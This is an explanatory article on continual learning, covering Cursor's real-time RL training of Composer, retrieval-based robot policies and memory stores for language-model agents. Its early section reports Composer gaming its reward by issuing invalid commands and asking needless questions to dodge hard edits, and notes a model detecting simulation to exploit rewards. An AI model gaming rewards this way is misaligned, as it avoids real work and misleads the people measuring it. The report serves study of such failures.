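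Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. Frequent releases keep the data close to on-policy, because the model being trained is nearly the same as the one users have just tried. In comparisons between versions on real users, edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 per cent and response delays fell by 10.3 per cent.

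#### How training exploited the reward

Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. The software originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

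The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so asking the user a question was less risky than attempting a difficult change. Composer began asking unnecessary questions to avoid the work, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. Tab had a similar incentive, a reward of zero for doing nothing, but there it was deliberate and reduced unwanted suggestions.

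This problem also occurs when training in simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there to get a better reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because users notice when the work isn't done. That holds only for faults users can see. If someone accepts an edit with a hidden security flaw and leaves it in place, the edit still counts as a success when the reward is calculated.

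## Retrieval for robots: adding demonstrations while the weights stay fixed

Every update described so far changes the weights. With retrieval, someone instead adds a few demonstrations of the new task to an external store. As the robot moves, the frozen policy receives the most relevant segment of a stored demonstration as an example.

Most robot policies can't use retrieved demonstrations straight away. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) point out in *RICL* that VLAs don't naturally learn to follow demonstrations in their input, because their training data are fairly narrow. Developers therefore usually train the policy once to use retrieved demonstrations, then freeze it and add only new recordings for new tasks.

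### One control step

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, describe a system called ReCAP, short for Retrieval-Conditioned Action Policy. It is unrelated to Physical Intelligence's RECAP, which trains a policy's weights on its own attempts. Suppose a robot with ReCAP has to put a bottle in a box:

1. At the start of the attempt, the software compares the instruction, the positions of the objects and the pose of the arm with the beginning of every stored recording. It keeps the five closest recordings.
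2. It then encodes the current scene. It locates the objects, reads the arm's pose and uses an image network to turn the camera picture into a list of numbers. Pictures that look alike give similar lists.
3. It compares this description with every moment in the five recordings and picks the closest one.
4. It takes the 16 frames that start at that moment, with their images and movements.
5. The policy receives this stretch along with the current observation and predicts the robot's next movements.
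6. The robot carries out the first of them, and the software goes back to step 2.

The distance in step 3 is a weighted sum:

distance = w₁ × object difference + w₂ × pose difference + w₃ × image difference

In one set of experiments, the arm's pose had a weight of 1 and the image a weight of 0.1. Suppose two stored moments have the objects in equally good positions. The first has a pose difference of 0.2 and an image difference of 0.5, for a weighted total of 0.25. The second looks more like the current scene, with an image difference of 0.1, but its pose difference of 0.4 brings its total to 0.41. The software picks the first moment because its closer pose gives it the lower total.

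Searching again at every step lets the robot react to surprises. If the bottle slips, the next search can return an earlier moment in a demonstration, when the hand was still reaching for the bottle.

### Replay, guidance or training data

The simplest way to use a retrieved movement is to repeat it. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) tested this on games and simulated robot tasks by finding the stored state nearest to the current one and outputting the action recorded there, without a neural policy. This matched or beat large general-purpose agents in environments that were new to those agents. On a real arm, however, direct replay had low success rates on three simple tasks, so Sridhar and colleagues dropped it from their harder tests. A replayed grasp will miss a mug that stands 5 centimetres to the left of its position in the recording.

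A frozen policy can instead use the retrieved movement as guidance and adapt it to the scene in front of the robot, as in ReCAP, REGENT and RICL.

Retrieved recordings can also serve as training data. *STRAP* (Memmel, Berg and colleagues, 2024) starts from a handful of demonstrations of a new task and cuts them wherever the arm almost stops, since a pause often separates two motions. It then searches a large dataset for similar segments. If the new task is to put a mug in a drawer and close the drawer, it might take the grasp from one old task and the closing movement from another.

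The search allows for differences in speed. If each image were a single number, the query 1, 3 would perfectly match the 1, 1, 3 in the recording 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, because one query frame can match both 1s.

STRAP then trains a policy on the new and retrieved recordings together, so it updates the weights and needs another training run for each new task. The same is true of RARA, which also searches old demonstrations only for training data.

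### ReCAP: a retrieved movement plus a correction

ReCAP can retrieve demonstrations that a different body performed, such as another robot arm or a human hand. The policy calculates

action = retrieved action + learned correction

Suppose a person's hand moved 4 centimetres forward and 2 down to reach a bottle, but the robot's longer gripper should go down only 1.5. The policy only has to supply the difference, which is half a centimetre up.

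The policy learns these corrections by training once on paired demonstrations, which show both bodies doing the same tasks. During training, the search also compares the movements that come next, so the retrieved stretch is usually close to the right answer. In use, the robot's next movements are unknown, so the search can't compare them, and its matches may be worse than those the policy trained on.

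Park and colleagues built ReCAP on a world action model. Training the model to predict future camera images helped mainly when combined with the correction formula. On a simulated pushing task, success in unfamiliar conditions was 34.9 per cent with both, 27.4 with either alone and 26.3 with neither. Retrieval also raised the success of π0.5, an ordinary VLA, from 6.6 to 25.1 per cent.

#### Results in simulation

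In the pushing task, PushT, a robot must push a T-shaped block into a target position. ReCAP controlled a robot with a triangular pusher, while the stored demonstrations came from a robot with a disc-shaped one. The policy trained on 100 paired demonstrations with the target turned 45 degrees to either side. Park and colleagues then tested it at seven other target angles.

A harder test used RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. The policy trained on five tasks, with 246 pairs of recordings from two types of robot. It then attempted five new tasks using only the other robot's demonstrations of them. The table gives success rates in per cent.

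| Method | PushT, seven new angles | RoboTwin, five new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Direct replay | 16.9 | 26.0 |
| One policy trained on both bodies' data | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| ReCAP | 34.9 | 31.5 |

ReCAP's advantage over direct replay is large on PushT but small on RoboTwin. The RoboTwin scores are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests 40 attempts per task. Out of 200 attempts, ReCAP would then have succeeded 63 times and replay 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ReCAP's RoboTwin results also varied widely between tasks. It succeeded 45 to 48 per cent of the time at ringing a bell, handing over a microphone and lifting a pot, but only 5 per cent of the time at putting a pill bottle on a pad.

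Adding demonstrations to the store improved results in both simulators with no further training. On PushT, success at a given angle often rose well before the store contained demonstrations at that angle, so the policy could use those from neighbouring angles. On RoboTwin, average success rose from 9.0 to 31.5 per cent as the store grew from 11 to 35 tasks. Each increase came when the store gained demonstrations of one of the five test tasks. The other 25 or so tasks in the store seem to have contributed little.

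#### Human demonstrations for a real robot

For the real-robot test, a person wore a tracker that recorded wrist position. The policy trained on 25 paired demonstrations of opening a cabinet. Park and colleagues then added ten human demonstrations for each of two new tasks. Over ten attempts per task, ReCAP succeeded 80 per cent of the time at putting a bottle in a plastic box and 30 per cent at closing the cabinet. Without retrieval, the success rates were 10 and 0 per cent.

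The policy without retrieval had trained only on opening the cabinet, and it repeated that movement whatever the task. Outperforming this policy shows that the robot followed the human demonstrations, but the policy is an easy baseline to beat. The test did not include direct replay, so it is unclear how much the learned correction added.

#### Does ReCAP replace retraining?

None of the comparisons includes a policy fine-tuned on the target robot's own demonstrations of the new tasks, the procedure ReCAP is meant to replace. The closest is the policy trained on both bodies' data, but its recordings of the target robot cover only the original tasks. The experiments therefore show that retrieval helps a frozen policy, but not whether it works as well as retraining.

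Park and colleagues say that fine-tuning a recent world action model takes about 24 GPU-hours per task, and that demonstrations by remote control take about 18 times as long to collect as human-hand ones. They cite earlier papers for these numbers and did not measure either saving in their own experiments. Their overview diagram presents the second figure as "18× cheaper", but collection time is only part of the cost. ReCAP also can't use ordinary video, because each recording has to include both the hand's movements and the images.

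ReCAP also requires training. The RoboTwin policy took 20,000 training steps on eight GPUs, and a new type of robot would need another round of training with new paired demonstrations.

Fine-tuning can also take far fewer than 24 GPU-hours. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot model that adapted to new tasks in ten training steps, using five minutes of data per task. It averaged 83 per cent success over ten short tasks. With frozen weights and a single demonstration in its input, the same model averaged 59 per cent. An operator chose that demonstration by hand, so the result excludes any errors a search might make.

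### REGENT and RICL: trusting close matches more

REGENT and RICL combine the retrieved action with the policy's own prediction, in proportions that depend on how close the match is:

output = w × retrieved action + (1 − w) × predicted action, with w = e^(−λd)

Here d is the distance between the current situation and the stored one, and both systems set λ to 10. The retrieved action gets 61 per cent of the weight at a distance of 0.05 and 5 per cent at 0.3, and the policy's own action gets the rest. When the policy chooses between separate options, such as the buttons of a game controller, the formula mixes their probabilities.

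Sridhar and colleagues trained REGENT on 145 games and simulated tasks, then tested it on new ones with a store of demonstrations for each. REGENT outperformed JAT, a larger general-purpose agent, even after they fine-tuned JAT on the same demonstrations. Fine-tuning REGENT on those demonstrations improved it further. Without the mixing formula, REGENT did no better in new environments than an agent acting at random.

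RICL applies the idea to a real robot arm. Sridhar and colleagues started with a VLA called π0-FAST-DROID and used 400 demonstrations of 20 simple tasks, such as moving a cup to the left, to train it to use retrieved examples. They then recorded 20 demonstrations for each of eight new tasks, including dragging a squeegee and pushing down a toaster's lever. At each step, RICL retrieved the four stored moments whose top-camera view was most similar to the current one.

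| Policy | Frozen | Fine-tuned on the 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Original VLA | 2.5% | 31.67% |
| RICL | 31.25% | 61.67% |

Retrieval without further training apparently did as well as fine-tuning the original VLA, though the two columns probably cover different sets of tasks. With ten attempts per task, the frozen scores fit eight tasks (25 successes out of 80 for RICL), while the fine-tuned scores fit only six (19 out of 60 for the original VLA). If the two missing tasks were unusually hard or easy, leaving them out would skew the comparison between columns. Comparisons within a column are safer, and retrieval did better in both.

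The fine-tuned RICL still retrieved demonstrations while acting, so the best result came from combining retrieval and training. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that a policy with access to the demonstrations doesn't need to memorise them and can instead use its capacity to adapt them to the scene.

RICL didn't always copy what it retrieved. In all 20 demonstrations of moving a ridged plate, the gripper reached into one of the plate's hollows. RICL sometimes closed the gripper and pushed the plate from the side instead, which also worked. The examples may have helped it identify the right object and direction, while the movement came from its earlier training.

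The mixing formula doesn't suit every model. Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICTR*, adapted RICL to the newer π0.5 and found that, with mixing, it succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of attempts on a real robot. They removed the formula for their main comparisons, so the policy used the retrieved stretch only as input. On simulated LIBERO tasks, removing the formula raised π0.5's success rate from 26.2 to 41.2 per cent but barely changed the older model's. They suggest that the retrieved action is unreliable when objects are in different places, but the formula still uses it if the overall image looks similar.

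### Matches that mislead

A robot putting an aubergine in a box passes over the same part of the table before and after it lets go. The two camera images may look almost the same, but the correct next movements are opposite. A search based on appearance can therefore retrieve a demonstration of the right task from the wrong stage.

VICTR instead searches by progress through the task. A separate network takes one complete demonstration as input and estimates how far the robot has progressed, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0.6, the software retrieves the stored moment whose estimate is closest to 0.6. Both the network and the policy stay frozen when the robot takes on a new task.

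Macesanu and colleagues compared retrieval by appearance with retrieval by progress on eight new tasks for a two-armed robot, with ten stored demonstrations per task. The robot succeeded in 6.2 per cent of attempts without retrieval, 15.0 per cent with retrieval by appearance and 23.8 per cent with retrieval by progress. With ten attempts per task, the last two figures correspond to 12 and 19 successes out of 80, so even the best method failed in about three-quarters of attempts. When partly finished tasks earned credit, retrieval by progress scored 55.5 per cent and retrieval by appearance 42.1 per cent.

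Scenes can also look alike when the goals differ. Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help?*, found that RICL's search confused putting a bowl in a cabinet drawer with putting it on top of the cabinet. Retrieving examples of another task isn't always harmful, though. Early in one successful attempt to put milk in a basket, most of the retrieved examples showed the robot picking up soup or tomato sauce, which requires much the same movement.

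Testing the search on recorded demonstrations makes it look more accurate than it is in use. When Liu, Köster and colleagues used images from expert recordings as queries, 87 per cent of the retrieved moments came from the correct task, compared with 52 per cent when the queries came from the robot's own attempts. A small error takes the robot into a situation the expert never reached, where the search is less reliable, and a bad match can then lead to another error.

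Better matches didn't always produce better control. Adding the arm's pose to the search improved the matches by one standard measure, but the success rate fell from 40.0 per cent with images alone to 36.8 per cent. Choosing stored moments at random still gave 26.0 per cent. The comparison didn't include the policy with no retrieved examples, so some of that 26 per cent may be what the policy could already do.

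### Too little or too much influence

A well-matched demonstration is useless if it doesn't affect the robot's movements. *RA-VLA* (Jang, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to ordinary training, where the current image is usually enough to predict the demonstrated action, so the policy learns little from the retrieved demonstration. In the paper's version of RICL, replacing the retrieved stretch of demonstration with a random one changed the policy's output by only about 8 per cent of the output's size.

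RA-VLA adds a training penalty to correct this. At each training step, the policy predicts the action once with a relevant stretch and once with a random one. The penalty is

max(0, m − (error with random stretch − error with relevant stretch))

The penalty disappears only if the relevant stretch reduces the error by at least m. If m = 0.2 and the stretch reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.45, the penalty is 0.15. If it reduces the error to 0.3, the penalty is zero.

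With this penalty, swapping the stretch changed the output by 36 per cent. Success on unseen LIBERO-Goal tasks was 53.2 per cent, compared with 9.8 without the penalty. RA-VLA also trains its search to match similar movements rather than similar pictures. With a standard image search instead, success fell to 10.2 per cent. On a real arm, with 12 attempts at each of four unseen tasks, RA-VLA averaged 56 per cent success, compared with 35 for RICL and 8 for a policy without retrieval.

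Too much influence from the retrieved stretch can also cause failures. On PushT, Park and colleagues compared how strongly the policy drew on the stretch in successful and failed attempts. Failed attempts drew on it less than successful ones at angles near those in training, but more at angles further away. Blocking the policy's access to the stretch in one layer of the network made one or two of five failed attempts succeed at six of the seven angles. But at every angle it also made between one and four of five successful attempts fail, so simply reducing the influence isn't a solution.

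### When the store has no close match

A nearest-neighbour search always returns something, even if nothing in the store is relevant. The mixing formula in REGENT and RICL reduces the influence of a distant match, but the robot then relies on what the policy learned in training. With only five demonstrations, RICL began to behave like the original VLA, and in one attempt it moved an apple instead of the plate. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that RICL needs at least ten. RICL also struggled with movements very different from those in its training, such as a forehand with a tennis racket.

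For REGENT, Sridhar and colleagues proved a limit on how far the policy can fall short of the expert in an attempt of H steps, for tasks with a fixed set of possible actions:

shortfall ≤ min{H, H²(1 − e^(−λd))}

Here d is the largest distance between any possible situation and its nearest stored neighbour. More demonstrations reduce d and so tighten the limit. But if each step earns a reward of at most 1, a shortfall of H means complete failure, so the limit is informative only when the second term is below H. With λ = 10 and H = 100 steps, d would have to be under about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A store of 20 demonstrations can't cover a kitchen that densely, so the theorem explains why more recordings help but doesn't guarantee that a real robot will succeed.

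### Unfamiliar contact and new bodies

ReCAP's recordings contain the position and angle of the hand and the state of the gripper, but not how hard the gripper presses, which can differ even when two robots follow the same path. A movement that held one jar may crush or drop another that is slightly wider or more slippery, and a search based on images and positions may not detect the difference.

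In the RoboTwin microphone task, replaying the closest recording from the other robot knocked the microphone over, but ReCAP adjusted the grip and picked the microphone up. PushT also tests contact, because a triangle and a disc push the block differently. The learned correction succeeded twice as often as direct replay there. These experiments changed the shape of the robot's tools, so they provide little evidence about changes in weight or friction.

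Corrections also become less reliable when the retrieved movement is much faster or slower than the robot's own. ReCAP can add a correction only if both bodies' movements are described in the same way. A human wrist and a robot gripper both have a position and an angle, but the separate movements of a hand's five fingers have no direct equivalent in a two-fingered gripper. REGENT did poorly on simulated bodies it had not trained on, even when its store contained demonstrations of those bodies.

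Moving the camera can cause failures even if the robot stays the same. RICL worked with small shifts in viewpoint but not with larger ones, because it searches using images from the top camera. Someone who moves the camera may therefore have to record the demonstrations again.

### Searching in time to act

RICL's search takes less than a millisecond with a standard search index. Processing the results takes longer, because four retrieved examples make the policy's input about four times as long. RICL took about 1.33 times as long as the original VLA to carry out a task. It predicts 15 movements at a time and carries out three to eight of them before it searches again. At 15 movements per second, that is between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds of motion. Any extra delay means the robot is acting on an older view of the scene.

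RA-VLA avoids most of this delay by processing every stored stretch in advance and saving the results. Prediction time then stays nearly constant however many stretches the policy uses. The saved results are valid only while the part of the network that produced them stays frozen, so fine-tuning that part would require reprocessing the whole store.

General-purpose models are still too slow and imprecise to replace a robot policy in this setting. Macesanu and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control their robot directly, with and without the ten demonstrations that VICTR searches. Astra put a square on a peg in one of five attempts in each condition. With partial credit, it scored 50 per cent with the demonstrations and 40 per cent without them. It identified the right objects every time, but it responded slowly and had trouble with fine adjustments of grip and height.

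## Retrieval for language-model agents: stored experience and written skills

A language-model agent can use plain text from its store without further training because the model can already read it, whereas a robot policy usually needs training before it can follow a retrieved demonstration. If someone adds a sentence to the store, the agent can act on it the same day. The agent can also add sentences itself after each task, but the quality of the store then depends on how well the system can tell which attempts succeeded and what to learn from them.

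### From a finished task to a stored note

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes agent memory as a cycle. In outline, it works like this:

1. The software records an episode, which is one attempt at a task with its observations, actions and results.
2. A test, a user, a reviewer or the agent itself judges how the attempt went. The agent's own opinion is the weakest evidence, because a wrong guess about what happened can end up in the store as a fact.
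3. The agent decides whether to keep anything, and in what form.
4. During a later task, a search finds relevant entries and the software adds them to the model's input.
5. When new evidence arrives, the agent or its software revises, hides or deletes the entry.

An agent can store a whole episode, which preserves the details but takes up a lot of the model's input when retrieved. It can reduce the episode to a lesson of a sentence or two, which is easier to reuse but may omit the conditions under which it holds. It can also write a skill, which is a procedure in the form of instructions or a program. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes programs and saves the ones that work in the game. It discovered 3.3 times as many items as the baseline agents. However, skill libraries tend to grow without limit because few systems merge or retest old skills.

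An agent should revise a stored note according to what is wrong with it. If the note is false, the agent should correct it. If the note used to be true, the agent should add an end date rather than delete it, so that the history is kept. If the note is true only in some cases, the agent should narrow the conditions under which it applies. Any summary or skill based on the note may need the same change.

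### How a useful note goes out of date

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to issue refunds. A customer is owed $25, so the agent enters 25.00 in the payment tool. The tool rejects the call because it accepts only whole numbers of cents. The agent tries 2500, which works, and saves a note: "When issuing a refund, enter the amount in cents. For $25, enter 2500." The note prevents a failed call on every later refund.

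A few months later, the payment company changes the tool to accept dollars. The note still matches refund requests, so the search returns it. The agent enters 2500, and the customer receives $2,500.

The original mistake was harmless because the tool rejected it, but this one produces no error message. If the software treats every call that goes through as a success, it counts the overpayment as one and may rank the note higher in future searches. A better note would include the tool's version, the date and a link to the original error message. The agent could then check whether the version had changed before relying on the note.

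### Learning from verdicts and corrections

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much an agent gains from notes about its own work. It used the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays a customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents and make the right changes to a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The agent attempted all 97 tasks in each of four successive rounds.

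They compared three conditions. All three let the agent search the bank's documents, so any gain comes on top of ordinary document search.

- **No memory:** the agent keeps nothing between attempts.
- **Verdict only:** after each attempt, the agent learns whether it succeeded. It saves the action that worked or a warning against the one that failed, but it may not guess the right answer.
- **Corrections:** after a failure, the agent also sees the correct sequence of actions. It has to save a rule saying what to do in that situation, and the software rejects the rule if it leaves out an important value.

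The table shows the results for Mistral Large, a model with downloadable weights. The last column, calculated from the published results for each task, shows how often a success was followed by another success on the same task in the next round.

| Condition | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes repeated in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 11 of 18 (61%) |
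| Verdict only | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 28 of 43 (65%) |

With corrections, the agent solved 9 tasks in the first round, then 18, 16 and 23 in the next three. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, compared with only 5 when it was given verdicts alone. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. Tablan and colleagues did not test Sonnet with verdicts alone.

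#### Retained and lost successes

The agent with no memory repeated 61 per cent of its successes, because most of them came from a few tasks it could solve reliably. Retention is evidence of learning only if it exceeds that level. With corrections, Mistral barely exceeded it. Sonnet did better, repeating 83 per cent of its successes with corrections, compared with 70 per cent without memory.

Verdicts alone gave Mistral the highest retention, but not necessarily because they produce more durable notes. Mistral solved 16 tasks in that condition, 11 of which it could also solve without memory. Corrections helped it solve many harder tasks, which it was also more likely to fail later.

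Notes can also interfere with work that an agent already does well. Mistral solved 13 tasks without memory, but it never solved 2 of them when it had verdicts, or 3 of them when it had corrections. With corrections, Sonnet never solved 6 of the 40 tasks it had solved without memory. It had solved five of those only once, so chance could explain these failures. It had solved the sixth in three of four attempts without memory, but failed all four with its own notes. It passed all four with Mistral's notes.

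#### General lessons or stored answers?

The agent saw the same tasks repeatedly, and the corrections told it what to do. Tablan and colleagues argue that it still had to recognise each situation, not just look up an answer, because the simulated customer spoke differently each time. They also point out that one model's notes helped the other. Mistral's success rate reached 28.9 per cent with Sonnet's finished notes, and Sonnet's reached 31.4 per cent with Mistral's notes.

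But the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would have helped it too. The more informative first-round scores were close to the no-memory level for both models, even though the store contained lessons from most of the other tasks by the end of that round. Lessons from one task apparently did little to help with the others. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. Their results support using notes for requests that recur, but they don't show that the agent became better at banking in general.

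The team works for The Memory Company, tested the company's own product, Spark, and ran each condition once. The feedback in the test was always correct, but a real support team would sometimes give the agent late or wrong feedback.

The exchange of notes suggests an advantage over training. If a company replaces its language model, the new one can probably use the old notes, but a LoRA module works only with the model it was trained with.

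### The Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam* covers work that changes from one assignment to the next. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chip, then uses the list to explain a faulty counter. At later levels it adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes a notice for customers.

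The researchers tested 17 configurations, each combining a language model with a harness (the software that runs the model and manages its notes). The models' weights stayed frozen. Each configuration went through all 120 tasks in the same order and could carry notes from one task to the next. In one run, it could submit its work once per level. In another, it could revise and resubmit failed work after learning which broad category of requirements it had missed.

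The table shows five of the configurations.

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback | Tasks finished, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |

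The best configuration passed fewer than half of the levels. Feedback and a second submission helped 16 of the 17 configurations, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points.

#### Do the scores measure learning?

These scores reflect both general ability and learning. An agent that learned nothing could still beat every configuration in the exam. With an 80 per cent chance of passing each level, it would pass 54 per cent of levels on average and finish 33 per cent of tasks.

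The gain from feedback can't be attributed to learning alone either, because the agent could use the feedback to repair the same piece of work. Success at later levels also doesn't prove that the agent remembered a lesson. In 88 of the 120 tasks, the instructions or marking criteria refer to files from earlier levels, which stay in the workspace, so the agent may only have to open them.

A clearer test would compare an agent that keeps its notes with one whose notes are erased before each task. The *Continual Learning Exam* paper describes this comparison but reports no results from it.

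The harness makes a large difference. With feedback, the same six models completed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may have made better use of experience, but it also processed 1.9 times as much text on average.

The marking adds some uncertainty. An AI agent marks each submission, which passes only if it meets every item on its checklist, so one wrong mark can fail a submission that should have passed. In a check of 732 items, the agent agreed with human markers on 96.9 per cent and disagreed on about 23 items.

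Newer models did not always do better. With feedback, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5 per cent of levels, Gemini 3.7 Flash 33.7 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30.7 per cent. The exam did not include GPT-6 Astra or other models of that generation, so the 47.7 per cent result is weak evidence of the limit of current agents.

### How a store can forget while keeping every record

An agent with frozen weights can still lose a skill, even if nobody deletes the note that it depends on. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* sets out four conditions that must all hold for a lesson to last:

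1. **Preservation:** the lesson is still in the store.
2. **Access:** the search finds it when the agent needs it.
3. **Use:** the model takes it into account.
4. **Effect:** the agent does better than it would have done without it.

In the banking tests, every correction should have left the right actions in the store. Mistral still never solved 65 of the 97 tasks with corrections, so preserving the right actions was not enough. The published scores don't show which of the other three conditions failed. Developers could find out by looking for the right note in the search logs, then checking whether removing it from the model's input changes what the agent does.

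#### The right note is not found, or is ignored

A particular note becomes harder to find as the store grows. Suppose the software gives the model the five notes that most closely match the wording of a request. The note about entering refunds in cents may rank first among 50 notes. After a year there may be 5,000 notes, and six of them may match a new request more closely. The old note then ranks seventh, so the software doesn't give it to the model.

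Retrieving more text can help, especially when the store is large. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* includes an experiment on questions about long conversations. Raising the retrieved text from 512 to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) improved the score by 0.9 points when the store held an eighth of the history and by 3.8 points when it held the full history.

But models can fail to use relevant material in a long input, and some can state that a fact has changed yet still answer as if it hadn't. In the refund example, the agent might retrieve both the old note and the new instructions and still enter the amount in cents.

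#### More experience, worse answers

The same paper includes a test in which performance fell as experience accumulated. The agent used Mem0, a widely used memory system, with a frozen model from the Qwen3 family. It processed a series of training conversations and answered the same 50 questions at several points along the way. The researchers compared its scores with those of an agent whose memory they had reset:

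| Training conversations | Difference from the reset agent |
|---|---|
| 64 | +7.1 points |
| 128 | −10.4 points |
| 256 | −13.9 points |

These figures average three random orders of the conversations. The store never reached its size limit, so the problem was not simply a lack of space. Regularly condensing the store cut its final size by about half, but the agent still did worse than the one with no accumulated memory. The test measured only the fourth condition, effect, so it can't show whether the search returned the wrong notes, the notes contained errors or the model misused them.

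#### Errors that produce more errors

A bad note can also lead to more bad records. If the agent overpays ten customers because of the outdated refund note, and the software records those payments as successes, the store gains ten more examples of the same mistake, and deleting the original note does not remove them.

Xiong and others (2025), cited in a survey by Luo and colleagues, report that letting a store grow without restriction harms agents, because errors spread through it and contaminate later learning. They also note that agents strongly tend to copy past successes, which can lead to mistakes after even a small change in circumstances.

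Condensing notes can introduce errors too. If the agent merges several refund notes into the rule "enter all amounts in cents", it may apply the rule to tools that don't use cents. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites a study in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the memory, making it more useful at first and then less useful. If the original episodes are kept, developers can check doubtful summaries against them.

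Accidental errors of this kind need no attacker, though anyone who can get text into the store can also plant false notes deliberately.

### Does the agent itself learn?

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that notes leave the model's own competence unchanged. They compare a store of notes to a diary. A person who writes down a lesson benefits only if they look it up at the right moment, but they can use a lesson they have absorbed anywhere. A frozen model has the same weights after a thousand tasks as before the first, so without its notes it is no more capable than it was at the start.

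This follows from the definition of "frozen." Their stronger claim is that an agent relying on stored examples may need far more of them than a trained model would to handle new combinations of familiar elements.

#### The formal condition

Suppose a shop has 100 discount offers and its own rule for what happens when a customer combines two of them. There are N = 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. The agent has stored the correct result for n of these pairs, and it answers those correctly. For any other pair, it retrieves some examples, and the frozen model must work out the answer from them.

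The argument depends on one condition: the model's accuracy on pairs missing from the store never exceeds some limit a, which is below the accuracy the shop wants. The agent's accuracy over all pairs is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy T, the agent therefore needs at least

n ≥ N × (T − a) / (1 − a)

If a is 0.6 and the target is 0.9, the agent needs three quarters of all pairs, or 3,713 stored examples. With 200 offers there are 19,900 pairs, and the agent needs 14,925 examples. Doubling the number of offers roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

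The number of examples a suitable training method needs depends on how complicated the rule is. If the larger discount always replaces the smaller one, a few examples might be enough for any number of offers. But the proof assumes the training method can find the rule. It doesn't show that fine-tuning a large language model would find it, and it doesn't account for the damage that training might do to older skills.

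#### The reply from learning in context

A language model can also work out a rule from examples in its input (in-context learning). If the frozen model sees ten discounts and correctly infers the rule, a rises towards 1. The agent could also save the rule, since one sentence can cover all 4,950 pairs. Xu and colleagues accept this argument, and their theorem no longer gives training an advantage once the model's accuracy on new pairs reaches the target.

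Frozen models can do this well when they have the right text, as Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found when they gave one the correct articles about recent disasters.

Xu and colleagues cite other comparisons with mixed results. In one, agents did better when they trained on their reflections than when they stored them as text, and the gap was larger on new types of question. In another, fine-tuning and in-context learning generalised about equally well to unfamiliar data when both used the same model and examples.

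Part of the disagreement is about whether the learner is the model or the whole system. In the banking tests, the system improved although Mistral's weights never changed. A customer who gets the right result has no reason to care where the lesson was stored. The location matters more when the search fails to find the note, or when the lesson would help in a situation that looks nothing like the original one.

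Xu and colleagues recommend using both methods. Facts that change quickly or concern one user would stay in the store, where developers can inspect and delete them. Lessons that need to work without a lookup could go into the weights after passing tests for accuracy, retention and security.

They did not test their claim on a leading model with equal computing budgets. They say it would count against the claim if a frozen agent with a store consistently matched a trainable one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources. They write that retrieval might be entirely sufficient in any field where that happened.

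## Experiments that compare training with retrieval or combine them

Few experiments fairly test whether a frozen agent that retrieves from a store performs as well as a trained one. Suppose developers train one agent on recordings of cleaning tasks and give a frozen agent a store of recordings of heating tasks. If they test both on heating, the frozen agent will probably do better. That would show that relevant recordings help, but not whether it is better to train on them or retrieve them.

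### What a fair comparison holds equal

In a comparison of training with retrieval, both agents should start from the same base model and learn from the same experience. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), which studies a model that condenses documents into an internal memory, gives some of its baselines the same experience by fine-tuning them on the same data as its own model.

Computation is harder to equalise, because training uses a lot of it once, while retrieval adds some every time the model acts by lengthening its input. A comparison should report both. The training also has to run long enough. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, found that agents often kept getting better at their tasks long after their prediction error on held-back episodes had started to rise. Developers commonly stop training when that error rises, which here would have made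 training look weaker than it was.

The tests should cover old tasks, newly learned tasks and unfamiliar kinds of tasks, because an agent can do well on one group and badly on another. Old tasks show how much the agent has forgotten, new ones show how much it has learned, and unfamiliar ones show how far that learning carries over.

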